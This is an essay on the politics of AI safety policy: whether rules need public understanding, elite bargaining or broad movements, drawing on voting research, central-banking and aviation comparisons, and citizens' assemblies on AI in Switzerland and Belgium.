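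The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, and answering a survey is very different from voting. Still, the experiment challenges the view that public ignorance is harmless to an expert institution. The institution's supporters didn't need to understand economics, only to know who would take over, and many of them had apparently never considered that.

Public understanding can't explain why the Fed's independence has lasted, so other things must, including the law. Trump would have been the first president to remove a Fed official since the bank's creation in 1913, according to South China Morning Post's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The Court let Cook stay while her case continues, but only by five votes to four, as Almazora (2026) notes in *Supreme Court blocks Trump's bid to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*. Investors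 probably protect the Fed as well. If they expect politicians to take control, they expect inflation and demand higher interest, which raises the government's borrowing costs almost immediately. Voters also notice inflation when they shop, even if they don't know what the Fed does about it.

These protections do not always hold. DiGiuseppe and colleagues note that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, fired three central bank governors in less than two years because they would not follow his views on interest rates. Annual inflation in Turkey passed 80% in 2022, and the following year Erdogan appointed officials who raised rates steeply. He most likely changed course because the damage had become too great to ignore.

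### Aviation safety

Hardly any air passengers know how regulators certify aircraft, but they fly anyway. Experts protect them by learning from failures. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings. It can freely criticize the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules, because it writes none of its own. Since 1976, pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, usually without penalty. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American airliner had an accident that killed more than one passenger.

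Airlines broadly support this system because a crash frightens away customers, including those of airlines that did nothing wrong. Insurers also push for it.

Regulation with little public attention has also failed in aviation. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and few people outside the industry knew about the arrangement. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly forced their noses down, and 346 people died. Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020, after the crashes made them a public issue.

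Aviation safety and central banking have advantages that AI safety policy lacks. Their results are visible, whereas an AI safety rule may work without any visible effect. Their goals are also fairly settled. Everyone wants to prevent plane crashes, though people do argue about how much unemployment to accept in return for lower inflation. With AI, people still disagree about whether a catastrophe is a serious prospect.

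The industries' interests also differ. An airline that neglects safety risks losing passengers, but an AI company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a rival. If its model helped cause a pandemic, most of the victims would not be its customers. Mandatory incident reports could narrow the gap by making small AI failures as visible as small aviation failures, though only to the extent that small AI failures resemble large ones.

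*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an online essay that leans toward the expert view, gives two other examples of well-handled risks: biological weapons and asteroids, which officials deal with "without any popular demand". Neither example is very reassuring. Tracking asteroids doesn't cost any industry money, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous weapons program.

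### Leicht's case for keeping AI safety quiet

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that safety policy for frontier AI should avoid public attention for as long as possible. His first reason is that such policy has to be precise. Some policies do good if they are roughly right, but he thinks a slightly wrong safety rule can have the opposite of its intended effect. For example, a heavy-handed limit on releasing powerful models might lead companies to use them only internally, where the public has less influence over what happens.

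The right policy also keeps changing, as Leicht had argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, their demand would already have been unworkable. A small group of experts can drop a demand when the facts change, but a movement recruits people around its demand, and some of them will see any change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see from the number of deaths what still needed fixing, but AI safety has no such measure.

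Leicht also argues that public attention would tie AI safety to grievances that have little to do with it. Politicians connect a popular issue to whatever they already campaign on, so Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong critic of corporations, comes to favor a pause in AI development as part of his opposition to them. Support for such a policy then depends more on how people feel about the economy, or about Sanders, than on how dangerous AI is. If unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI.

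Finally, the founders of a movement can lose control of it, and it can then damage the support that already exists. To grow, it would have to recruit people who worry mainly about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and those concerns are easier to campaign on than loss of control over AI. Opponents could also dismiss all public concern as the work of paid organizers. Leicht thinks 99 senators voted against a ban on state AI laws in July 2025 partly because the opposition looked genuine. He also expects a movement's worst moments to discredit uninvolved experts, because many of them share its funders.

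The growing opposition to local data centers gives some support to his point about grievances, since a politician could satisfy the opponents without making any model safer. The argument from changing policy is weaker than it looks, because a law can leave the details to officials. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and it lets the European Commission change that amount. The public could keep demanding something simple, such as independent tests before release, while experts revise the tests every few months.

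Leicht accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution if AI takes many jobs, cannot pass without public pressure. He also thinks public pressure works well for blocking bad proposals, since people who agree on nothing else can still vote against the same proposal.

He says the democratic objection keeps him up at night. He answers that voters elect representatives to work on problems, including ones the voters have not yet noticed. In his view, those representatives may act first, and the public can then judge them on their record. He would give them until at least the next presidential election.

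Leicht's argument is a convincing defense of legislators who act before anyone asks them to. Most laws are made this way, and the argument fits Lippmann's account of what voters can do. But voters can judge a record only if they can find out what is in it, so the argument depends on the disclosure rules that the consent view requires. It also depends on the decisions being reversible, because a verdict in 2028 is of little use if the harm has already happened.

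However, Leicht also suggests that AI companies and advocates of regulation could coordinate their political spending to keep politicians from raising the subject. Acting early is part of a legislator's job, but that doesn't justify letting donors pay politicians to talk about something else and so decide which questions voters get to consider.

### Who wins when few people watch

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) gives a different reason to distrust quiet policymaking: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules, so political parties mostly avoid the issue. Organized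 managers generally got the rules they wanted.

Managers won more through their apparent expertise than through campaign donations. Legislators have little reason to study a technical subject that will gain them no votes, so they defer to people who seem to understand it, who often work for the companies. Governments also pass such questions to expert committees, many of whose members are managers or owe their seats to firms. Journalists call the same people for quotes.

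Once the public cares, politicians can win votes by taking a side, and deference becomes politically risky. Culpepper contrasts takeovers with executive pay, which the public cares about more. *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on his book, gives the example of conflicts of interest at accounting firms. The subject seemed dull until fraud at the energy company Enron came to light in 2001. Business then lost much of its ability to shape the outcome.

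The original evidence covers a narrow set of rules, and managers can win without everyone else losing. But the pattern seems to extend beyond takeovers. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) discusses research on Ireland, where governments and American technology companies made informal bargains over low taxes that survived the financial crisis and the austerity that followed. Business can also win when the public is paying attention. When Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax, business groups stayed united, described it as a threat to small firms and helped to turn opinion against it. They lost other Swiss votes, on executive pay and immigration.

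Leicht replies that advocates of AI regulation, unlike the "scrappy NGOs" that fought big tobacco, now have plenty of money and good ideas and are present in Washington when officials write policy. He concedes that companies still have more money, but he thinks the advocates' position in Washington makes up for it. Another case in Culpepper's later article gives this reply some support. In Denmark, powerful unions also did well from quiet bargains, so low public attention seems to favor whoever has access and expertise, whether or not that is business.

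The advocates can match AI companies on access to legislators more easily than on expertise. They can hire excellent researchers, but much of the evidence stays inside the companies, so legislators who defer to whoever knows most will often defer to the developer. Money does not solve that problem, though a law giving outside inspectors access to the evidence would help.

Leicht's reply also depends on the public. He says that part of the advocates' strength is "projected future salience": companies accept moderate rules now because they fear that an angry public will demand harsher ones later. He calls it rational for advocates to raise the alarm if companies refuse all compromise. His quiet bargains therefore work only while companies believe that the public could demand harsher rules, and supporters of a mass movement would say that someone has to make that threat believable.

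### Which policies each side expects to survive

Neither Leicht nor Culpepper set out a theory of durability, but their arguments imply different predictions.

| Kind of policy | What Leicht's argument implies | What Culpepper's argument implies |
|---|---|---|
| A little-known rule that companies can easily live with | It lasts, and experts keep it up to date. | It lasts, because companies have no reason to attack it. |
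| A little-known rule that costs companies a lot | It can last if its defenders have money and access, and if companies fear something worse. | It may stay on the books, but companies win exemptions that hardly anyone notices. |
| A rule that came from public pressure | It changes with the public mood, or outlives its usefulness because nobody dares to revise it. | It holds while people keep watching and weakens when they stop. |

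The two arguments differ most over costly rules that few people have heard of. Testing them on such a rule would require tracking its exemptions, budget and enforcement as well as its text.

Aviation offers a good test of the predictions about public pressure. After an airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009 and killed 50 people, the victims' families campaigned for stricter rules. Congress responded in 2010 with a law under which new airline copilots normally need 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from about 250. Both pilots had more than 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have kept either out of the cockpit. Leicht's worry about precision seems justified here, but the rule has not been volatile. Regional airlines have lobbied against it for years, but Congress kept it when it renewed the aviation laws in 2024, and the families were still going to Washington to defend it 15 years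 after the crash.

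## The view that concern and trusted guides are enough

The families who defended the 1,500-hour rule wanted safer flights and needed someone to tell them which rule would help, but they did not need to know how to fly an airliner. Some political scientists and AI campaigners think a whole public can work this way. In their view, most voters never have to study the subject, as long as they are concerned about it and have people they trust to advise them.

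On this view, an AI policy is legitimate if voters back it and would still have backed it with more knowledge, because their ignorance has then done them no harm. It lasts if enough voters care about it that politicians are afraid to drop it, even if few of those voters could explain it.

### Five insurance measures and one clue

The best-known evidence comes from November 1988, when Californians faced five rival ballot measures on insurance, after car insurance premiums had risen by 22% in 1986 alone. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Reform in California*, an account from the winning side, consumer advocates proposed a 20% cut in rates and insurers answered with three measures of their own. One of these, Proposition 104, would have cancelled the cut if it won more votes than the advocates' measure. The campaigns spent over $80 million. In a poll that Los Angeles Times' *The State*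 (1988) reported a week before the vote, 81% said television commercials had made the issues more confusing.

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, the political scientist Lupia (1994) used an exit poll to ask voters which of the five measures would do each of four things, such as limiting lawyers' fees or stopping insurers from charging more in certain neighborhoods. He also asked where the insurance industry stood on each measure. The table shows by how many percentage points poorly informed voters differed from voters who knew both the details and the industry's position.

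| Measure and sponsor | Knew only the industry's position | Knew neither | Knew only the industry's position (stricter score) | Knew neither (stricter score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| 101, an insurance company | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| 103, consumer advocates | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| 104, insurers | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| 106, insurers | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

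Voters who knew few details but knew the insurance industry's position voted almost exactly the same way as well-informed voters. Voters who knew neither differed from well-informed voters by almost 50 points on Proposition 103. *Shortcuts to Deliberation?* (Binder, Boudreau and Kousser, 2011) explains that Lupia assumed people who buy insurance would see the industry's interests as opposed to their own, so they could vote against what insurers wanted.

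Lupia's test of knowledge was generous because it gave voters points for leaving wrong answers blank, so someone guessing at random had roughly an even chance of counting as well informed. A stricter score counts only the answers voters gave and subtracts a point for each wrong one. The shortcut looks less effective on that score, but voters who used it were still much closer to the well-informed group than voters who knew neither the shortcut nor the facts.

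Voters who knew the details but not the industry's position differed from the best-informed group by 6 to 26 points on Lupia's score, so knowing who was behind a measure apparently mattered more than knowing what was in it. But people who knew the industry's position may also have been angrier with insurers or more interested in politics, and an exit poll in one city can't separate those explanations.

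Proposition 103 was the only measure to pass, with 51% of the vote. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Public's Enthusiasm Over Prop. 103 Passage Has Risen, Poll Finds*, nearly two thirds of Californians later thought passing it had been a good thing. The law still governed insurance rates in the state more than 35 years later. Public loyalty doesn't fully explain why it lasted, because California's constitution stops legislators from changing a law passed by voters unless voters approve the change or the law itself allows it.

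### When advice is worth following

Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, counts a voter as competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. Following a good cue can also be a way of consenting, although someone who cares about consent may object that reaching the right answer is not the same as agreeing to it. Most people would say that a patient has consented to an operation if she asks her sister, a nurse, and takes her advice. A voter who follows a cue consents in a similar way, provided that the person giving it has real expertise and no conflict of interest.

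Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins used a mathematical model to work out when advice helps. Suppose a voter doesn't know whether a bill on AI testing would be good for her, but an adviser does. He tells her the truth if he shares her interests and lies if he doesn't. If there is an 80% chance that he shares them, she will vote correctly 80% of the time by following him. At 50%, following him is no better than tossing a coin. An adviser who knows nothing about the bill can't help her, even if he shares her interests.

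In the model, a voter follows advice only if she thinks the adviser probably shares her interests and may know something she does not. To benefit, she also has to be right about him. Institutions can help by punishing lies or checking some of what advisers say. Lupia and McCubbins tested this in a laboratory, where volunteers earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Their advisers sometimes earned money when the volunteers got it wrong. Lupia concludes that people can choose well without knowing the details, but only under the right conditions. Lupia (1991) showed in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* that when voters have no credible guide, even sensible ones can choose the option they would like least, and rich interest groups can take advantage of that.

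Research on later votes gives some support to cues. Binder studied four California ballot measures from February 2008 on gambling agreements with Native American tribes. Voters who knew Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger supported the agreements, and who thought he represented people like them, were 10 points more likely to vote in line with their own stated preferences. Among the least informed voters, the difference was 14 points. Binder and colleagues also describe a Swiss study in which poorly informed voters who knew the parties' recommendations voted more like well-informed ones.

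A survey in San Diego is harder to reconcile with Lupia's argument. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 voters in November 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. As in Lupia's study, voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure made much the same choices as voters who knew the basic facts. But voters who knew neither were just as likely to vote in line with what they said they wanted from energy policy. The sample was unusually well educated, which may explain part of this. With that caveat, the result suggests that uninformed voters can still vote for the policies they want, but knowing the utilities' position seems not to have helped voters do so.

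Burnett and colleagues also found that supporters of renewable energy voted against the measure far more often than opponents of renewable energy voted for it. They suspect that many people vote no when a proposal is complicated. If so, a public worried about AI might still reject a ballot measure on AI safety, because such a measure would almost certainly be complicated.

### Do the mistakes cancel out?

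Lau and Redlawsk (2001) cite their own estimate that about 75% of voters in recent American presidential elections chose as they would have if fully informed. The other quarter would do little harm if their mistakes canceled out. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who studied half a century of American opinion polls, argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that mistakes mostly do cancel out. One person's answers to the same question may change from month to month for no good reason, but other people's answers change in the opposite direction, so the average over thousands of people is much steadier. Page and Shapiro thought this average usually responded sensibly to events.

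Suppose that 10% of voters are well informed about an AI bill and support it by 70 to 30. The other 90% know nothing about it and choose at random, so they split evenly. The informed voters give the bill 7% of the total vote and the others give it 45%, so it wins with 52%. The informed tenth has in effect decided the result, because luck hardly matters in a large electorate. If a million people each toss a coin, the share of heads will usually be within 0.1 percentage points of 50%.

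Now suppose the uninformed voters lean against the bill by 53 to 47. They give it 42.3% of the total vote instead of 45%, and it loses with 49.3%. Even a lean of just over 52 to 48 would have defeated it. The argument therefore fails when people's mistakes lean the same way, and the fewer informed voters there are, the smaller the lean needed to outvote them.

Many people clearly do make some mistakes about AI in the same direction, such as the common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. An advertising campaign can also push millions of people in the same direction, and a pollster's description of a bill can do the same to a whole sample, as happened in polling on SB 1047.

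In *How Arthur Lupia Changed My Mind*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues more generally that knowledge systematically changes people's policy preferences, as Althaus also found. According to Caplan, part of Lupia's answer is that researchers have often scored tests of political knowledge badly. But random scoring mistakes would blur the difference between informed and uninformed people, so they are more likely to hide an effect of knowledge than to create one.

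Cues from a trusted guide can reduce shared mistakes or add to them. A guide who is right can bring uninformed voters closer to the choice that informed voters make, but one who is wrong gives all her followers the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out.

### A movement about jobs, children and data centers

Some AI campaigners want to build a broad movement on worries people already have and use its pressure to win rules on frontier AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are ordinary people) presents their case. At most a couple of hundred people came to a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office against the race to build more powerful AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks bigger protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He sees these issues as symptoms of the problem that worries AI safety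 researchers, which is that a few companies are gaining enormous power and nobody can hold them to account.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about human extinction but is willing to "take side roads to get to the destination". He wants ordinary people to explain the risks in their own communities, because people from the AI world sound like foreigners there. Lupia's model partly supports this approach. A neighbor is more likely than a Californian researcher to share a voter's interests, or at least to seem to. But the neighbor is less likely to know anything about AI, so she would have to pass on advice from someone who does.

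Supporters of such a movement think public hostility could slow unsafe development even if Congress never passed a law. In their view, an engineer is more likely to reveal evidence of danger if she expects the public to thank her. Companies that fear a backlash promise to be careful, and investors and regulators can later hold them to those promises. Public hostility also makes it riskier for politicians to give companies what they want, such as permission for a data center or a ban on state AI laws.

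Company promises look like the weakest part of this view. BP began calling itself "Beyond Petroleum" around 2000, but in 2025 it cut its planned spending on clean energy and put more money into oil and gas. Public opposition has a better record, since it helped save the Affordable Care Act from repeal in 2017 and stop the Keystone XL oil pipeline. It also suits voters who say no when in doubt. However, people who block a data center treat careful and reckless developers alike, and either kind can build somewhere else.

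Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which worries would move the most people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. This kept people from giving every message high marks, as they can on a rating scale.

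Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, whatever their wording, and those about existential risk did worst. In their summary, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme in every group, but in their detailed results it came second to last in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. They suggest it did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential trends grow, and have no experience of their own to compare with an AI takeover. They admit they have no direct evidence that these factors explain reactions to AI.

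The test shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any would get people to do anything. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, so extinction might also have scored higher with better warnings.

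People's priorities have also changed since then. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7% in December 2025. AI ranked level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living, at 61%. About half of the increase since August came by September, and the rest by early October. OpenAI disclosed several incidents with its models in those weeks, but the poll can't show whether they caused the rise. Asked for their two biggest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, more than chose the economy or society. That answer covered everything from scams to threats to humanity, so it doesn't show how many people fear extinction.

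Even a successful movement might win the wrong rules. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a popular movement only about catastrophic risk would be a mistake, but they think broader pressure could produce useful laws. For example, public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to mandatory tests before release, outside audits and legal liability, all of which could also help against catastrophes. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting environmental agenda. But they concede that the pressure might produce only parental controls. The legal power to demand tests would also carry over to catastrophic risks more easily than the skill to run them, because testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen requires different experts from testing how it treats a distressed teenager.

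Public anger can also be dangerous. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about the risk of extinction from AI. Transformer argues that organized politics would give frightened people a better outlet. That is plausible, but contact with an organized group may not be enough to prevent violence. The suspect had reportedly already posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack.

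### Whom people trust on AI

The people with the most power over AI would not be widely trusted as guides. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. It also found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024.

People trust independent experts more. Navigator Research, a polling project run by progressive groups, asked people to choose the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Of those who answered, 48% included independent experts from outside government and the industry, a third chose a new federal agency, 21% chose AI companies, 21% chose an international organization, and 17% trusted none of the options. But more than half left out the experts even though they had three choices. The poll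 option also named no specific experts, and calling them "independent" made them sound trustworthy. Experts publicly disagree about AI, so voters have to decide which of them to believe and whether any are really independent.

Distrust of AI companies may be less of a problem, because in California the most useful clue came from an industry that many voters disliked. Voters can likewise learn something about a bill from hearing that AI companies oppose it. But AI companies don't always agree. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A large company may also support a safety rule because its smaller rivals can't afford to comply, in which case its support is weak evidence that the rule would make anyone safer.

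Companies can also hide their involvement. In 1988, insurers tried to conceal their support for some of the ballot measures, and Binder and colleagues note that this misled voters into acting against their own interests. Today, AI executives and venture capitalists fund a political group called Leading the Future, whose name doesn't reveal its funders. According to Transformer, it has reported raising more than $75 million. Lupia recommends publicizing endorsements and making campaign money easier to trace, and Burnett and colleagues would put more information on the ballot. Either approach would be much easier than teaching millions of people how AI works.

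### When the guide is a party

Most voters already take advice from a political party, which helps them choose but could make AI policy less durable. If one party tells its voters that AI rules are necessary and the other calls the rules harmful, a law may last only until the next change of government. Pew's figures suggest that parties already affect whom people trust on AI.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
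|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys. Democrats then lost confidence in the government and Republicans gained some, much as views of the Fed's independence shifted after the 2024 election. The 67% who distrust the government on AI are therefore partly reacting to President Trump. The parties now also differ by 12 points in their views of AI companies, though Pew Research Center found no meaningful difference in 2024.

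Democrats and Republicans are closer on whether AI needs more regulation. Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more. If party leaders were causing the difference, independents would probably fall between the two parties, but they were the least supportive group. So the issue does not yet seem to have split along party lines. That could change quickly once Congress debates particular bills, because "more regulation" can mean child safety to one voter and limits on frontier models to another.

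Leaders who want AI rules to last therefore have a reason to agree on them across parties. Binder and colleagues describe the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi's research on 210 Swiss votes between 1981 and 2004, in which coalitions across party lines persuaded the public much better than divided ones. Agreement between parties would make good AI rules easier to pass and defend. But if both parties agreed on a bad rule, voters who relied on the parties for guidance would have nobody to warn them.

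## The view that a small informed group can stand in for the public

A group of ordinary people who owed nothing to either party could give that warning, if given time to study the rule. Citizens' assemblies put this idea into practice. Their members are chosen by lot to resemble the population, and they hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Supporters of assemblies agree that judging a policy takes some understanding of it, but they accept Downs's point that most voters have little reason to acquire it, so they ask a few people to study the policy.

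Informing a small group costs much less than informing the whole public. In 2024, the Belgian government paid 60 people €320 each, or about €19,000 in total, to spend three weekends learning about AI and discussing it. Offering every Belgian adult the same fee would have cost roughly €3 billion if all of them had accepted, and most would probably not have taken part.

The best-known defense of this view comes from the political scientist James Fishkin. An ordinary poll records opinions on questions people may never have considered. Fishkin wanted to know what people would think if they had a good opportunity to consider them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the answer describes a hypothetical public, better informed than the real one. Fishkin informs a random sample of people and then asks for their opinions, whereas Althaus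 had to estimate the opinions of such a public from those of people who were already informed. If an AI company agreed to brief the sample, the participants could even learn things that hardly any outsider knows.

If a small informed group can stand in for the public, an AI policy can be legitimate even though most people know nothing about it, because a fair sample of them has studied it and agreed. Supporters of this view also expect such a policy to last, because politicians should find it harder to dismiss a recommendation from a nurse, a farmer and a retired bus driver who spent several weekends on the subject than one from lobbyists or the other party.

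### From a lottery to a vote

Organizers usually begin by writing to thousands of randomly chosen people. As *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains, those who say yes enter a second lottery for the seats. Organizers normally weight this lottery so that the group resembles the population. Suppose graduates are 40% of the population but 50% of the volunteers. Giving each graduate two thirds of everyone else's chance would bring graduates' expected share of the seats to 40%.

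Members then read or hear a briefing, question experts and talk in small groups, where a facilitator keeps a few confident people from doing all the talking. In a citizens' assembly, they usually draft recommendations together and vote on them. In Fishkin's method, deliberative polling, participants instead fill in the same questionnaire before and after the discussions and never have to agree on anything, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). Answering privately makes it easier to hold an unpopular opinion.

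Deliberative polls also tend to be larger, which matters if the group is supposed to show what everyone would think. If 24 members of a 40-person assembly (60%) support a proposal, the vote does not show that most informed people would agree, because chance alone could easily put a random group of that size 15 points above or below the true figure for an informed public. With 1,000 people, the margin falls to about three points. Members also influence each other, so a second assembly of 40 with the same briefing might end up further from the true figure than the 15-point margin suggests.

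A small assembly can produce good ideas or notice a problem that officials have missed, but it is much less reliable as a measure of public opinion.

### Forty people in Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in detail how they were selected. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and everyone at them received an invitation to answer a survey about AI. The survey drew 734 responses, and 177 respondents, about one in 40 of those invited, said they were willing and able to attend all four days. The organizers then filled the 40 seats by weighted lottery and drew replacements when people dropped out.

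| | Answered the survey (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Attended (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Place themselves clearly on the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

People willing to give up two weekends were better educated than the other respondents, more likely to live near the university and less likely to be on the political right. The lottery more than reversed the difference in education, because it aimed to match the whole population rather than the survey respondents. It only partly corrected the differences in location and politics, though in a group this small the remaining political gap amounts to about one person. The canton of Jura ended up with eight seats and Neuchâtel with three, although Neuchâtel has more than twice as many inhabitants.

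The bigger problem probably arose earlier, when nine out of ten people did not answer the letter. The organizers suspect that some did not reply because they felt they weren't familiar enough with AI. If so, a group meant to stand in for a poorly informed public had too few of the people who knew least. The lottery could not select people who never replied, and it did not balance the group by how people felt about AI, though the survey had asked them.

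On the first day, members agreed on rules for their discussions, heard a lecture on AI from the EPFL professor Marcel Salathé and met two members of parliament. On the second day, they questioned experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups. They cut these to five on the third day and set objectives for each. On the last day, they drafted proposals, debated them together and voted where they could not agree, while someone edited the text on a large screen. They produced 20 proposals.

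The survey shows what people in the region worried about beforehand, so readers can check which of those worries the assembly took up.

| Worry | Share of survey respondents concerned | What the assembly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | A label certifying that a human made something |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection, and an independent body to audit good practice |
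| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | No specific proposal |
| Job losses | 59% | A tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and help with changing careers |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | Legislation on ethical use, checked by the same audit body |

The assembly made fairly concrete proposals on every worry except the one closest to frontier AI. In its preamble, it called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on what AI systems may decide on their own. It also wanted a new federal office for AI, which could work on dangerous models if the government told it to. But it did not propose testing such models before release, reporting accidents or preparing for a loss of control. Many of its proposals would instead fund education, research, and local clubs and festivals that bring people together away from their screens.

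Members may have heard little about uncontrollable AI, though perhaps they learned enough to decide that it was not a serious danger, or that Switzerland could do little about models built in California. Salathé's lecture covered the history of AI, how it works, what it takes to build, and Swiss projects. The politicians talked about digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. There was plenty to say about dangerous capabilities in November 2025, so an assembly that spent a day on them might have reached very different conclusions.

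EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, a news summary of the project, lists respondents' fears about hacking, deepfakes, privacy and jobs in order, but skips uncontrollable AI, which ranked above jobs. It does mention that 40% chose preventing uncontrolled AI as one of their two policy priorities. The issue still got lost between the survey and the proposals, which can happen without anyone hiding anything.

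### Sixty people in Belgium

Belgium's panel met from February to April 2024, while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The organizers wrote to 16,200 people and got 1,170 volunteers. They sent half the letters to poorer people, who volunteer less often, and paid for childcare and for hotels for people who lived far away. These efforts seem to have helped, since only three of the 60 members dropped out. Even so, 47% of the panel had been through higher education, against a target of 41%.

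Members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, reports that average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a 1-to-5 scale. Worry about AI's development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5.

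Those are large changes for three weekends. But there was no control group, so some of the change could have come from the news or from people's own use of chatbots that spring. The employment result is also hard to reconcile with what the panel wrote. An average of 1.5 means that members mostly disagreed that AI threatens employment, yet their text warns of rising unemployment and a "threat to many professions". They may have decided that good policy could prevent the damage, or their answers to a one-line question may have reflected the good mood of a friendly group on its last afternoon together.

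The panel's members also viewed AI favorably before the panel began. When asked on the first day whether AI has many useful applications, they gave an average answer of 4.9 out of 5, which suggests that people who thought AI useless had not accepted the invitation.

Members became less worried but did not turn against regulation. They were surprised that the AI Act did not class deepfakes as high-risk, and they wanted that changed. They also asked governments to tell people much more about AI and what officials were deciding about it. Tim Davies, who attended the launch of the findings, wrote in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) that many of them resembled those of a British panel his own organization had run in November 2023. Similar conclusions from two separate groups are less likely to be an accident of who took part. But Davies had an interest in finding the resemblance, and broad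 messages, such as helping workers without replacing them, are easy to match.

### Deliberative polls, and who pays for them

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several larger exercises on AI, some with Meta. In the first of these on generative AI, in 2023, the lab found that the views of AI users and non-users generally moved closer together after they discussed how chatbots should behave (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024).

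A second poll, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes it as five separate deliberations, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with nearly 900 participants. Another 1,033 people answered both questionnaires without deliberating. This design is much stronger than the Belgian one because, if only the participants change their answers, news events cannot be the reason.

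Participants came to like agents that ask before remembering things about a user, and agents that are open about what they are doing. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the lab's parent center at Stanford, reports that in several countries they also came to see more benefits in AI. However, fewer thought that AI would make people less lonely. Factual knowledge improved, though technical points such as hallucination remained difficult. The share who used AI also rose, which Meta probably welcomed. In Turkey, it went from nearly 70% to 84%.

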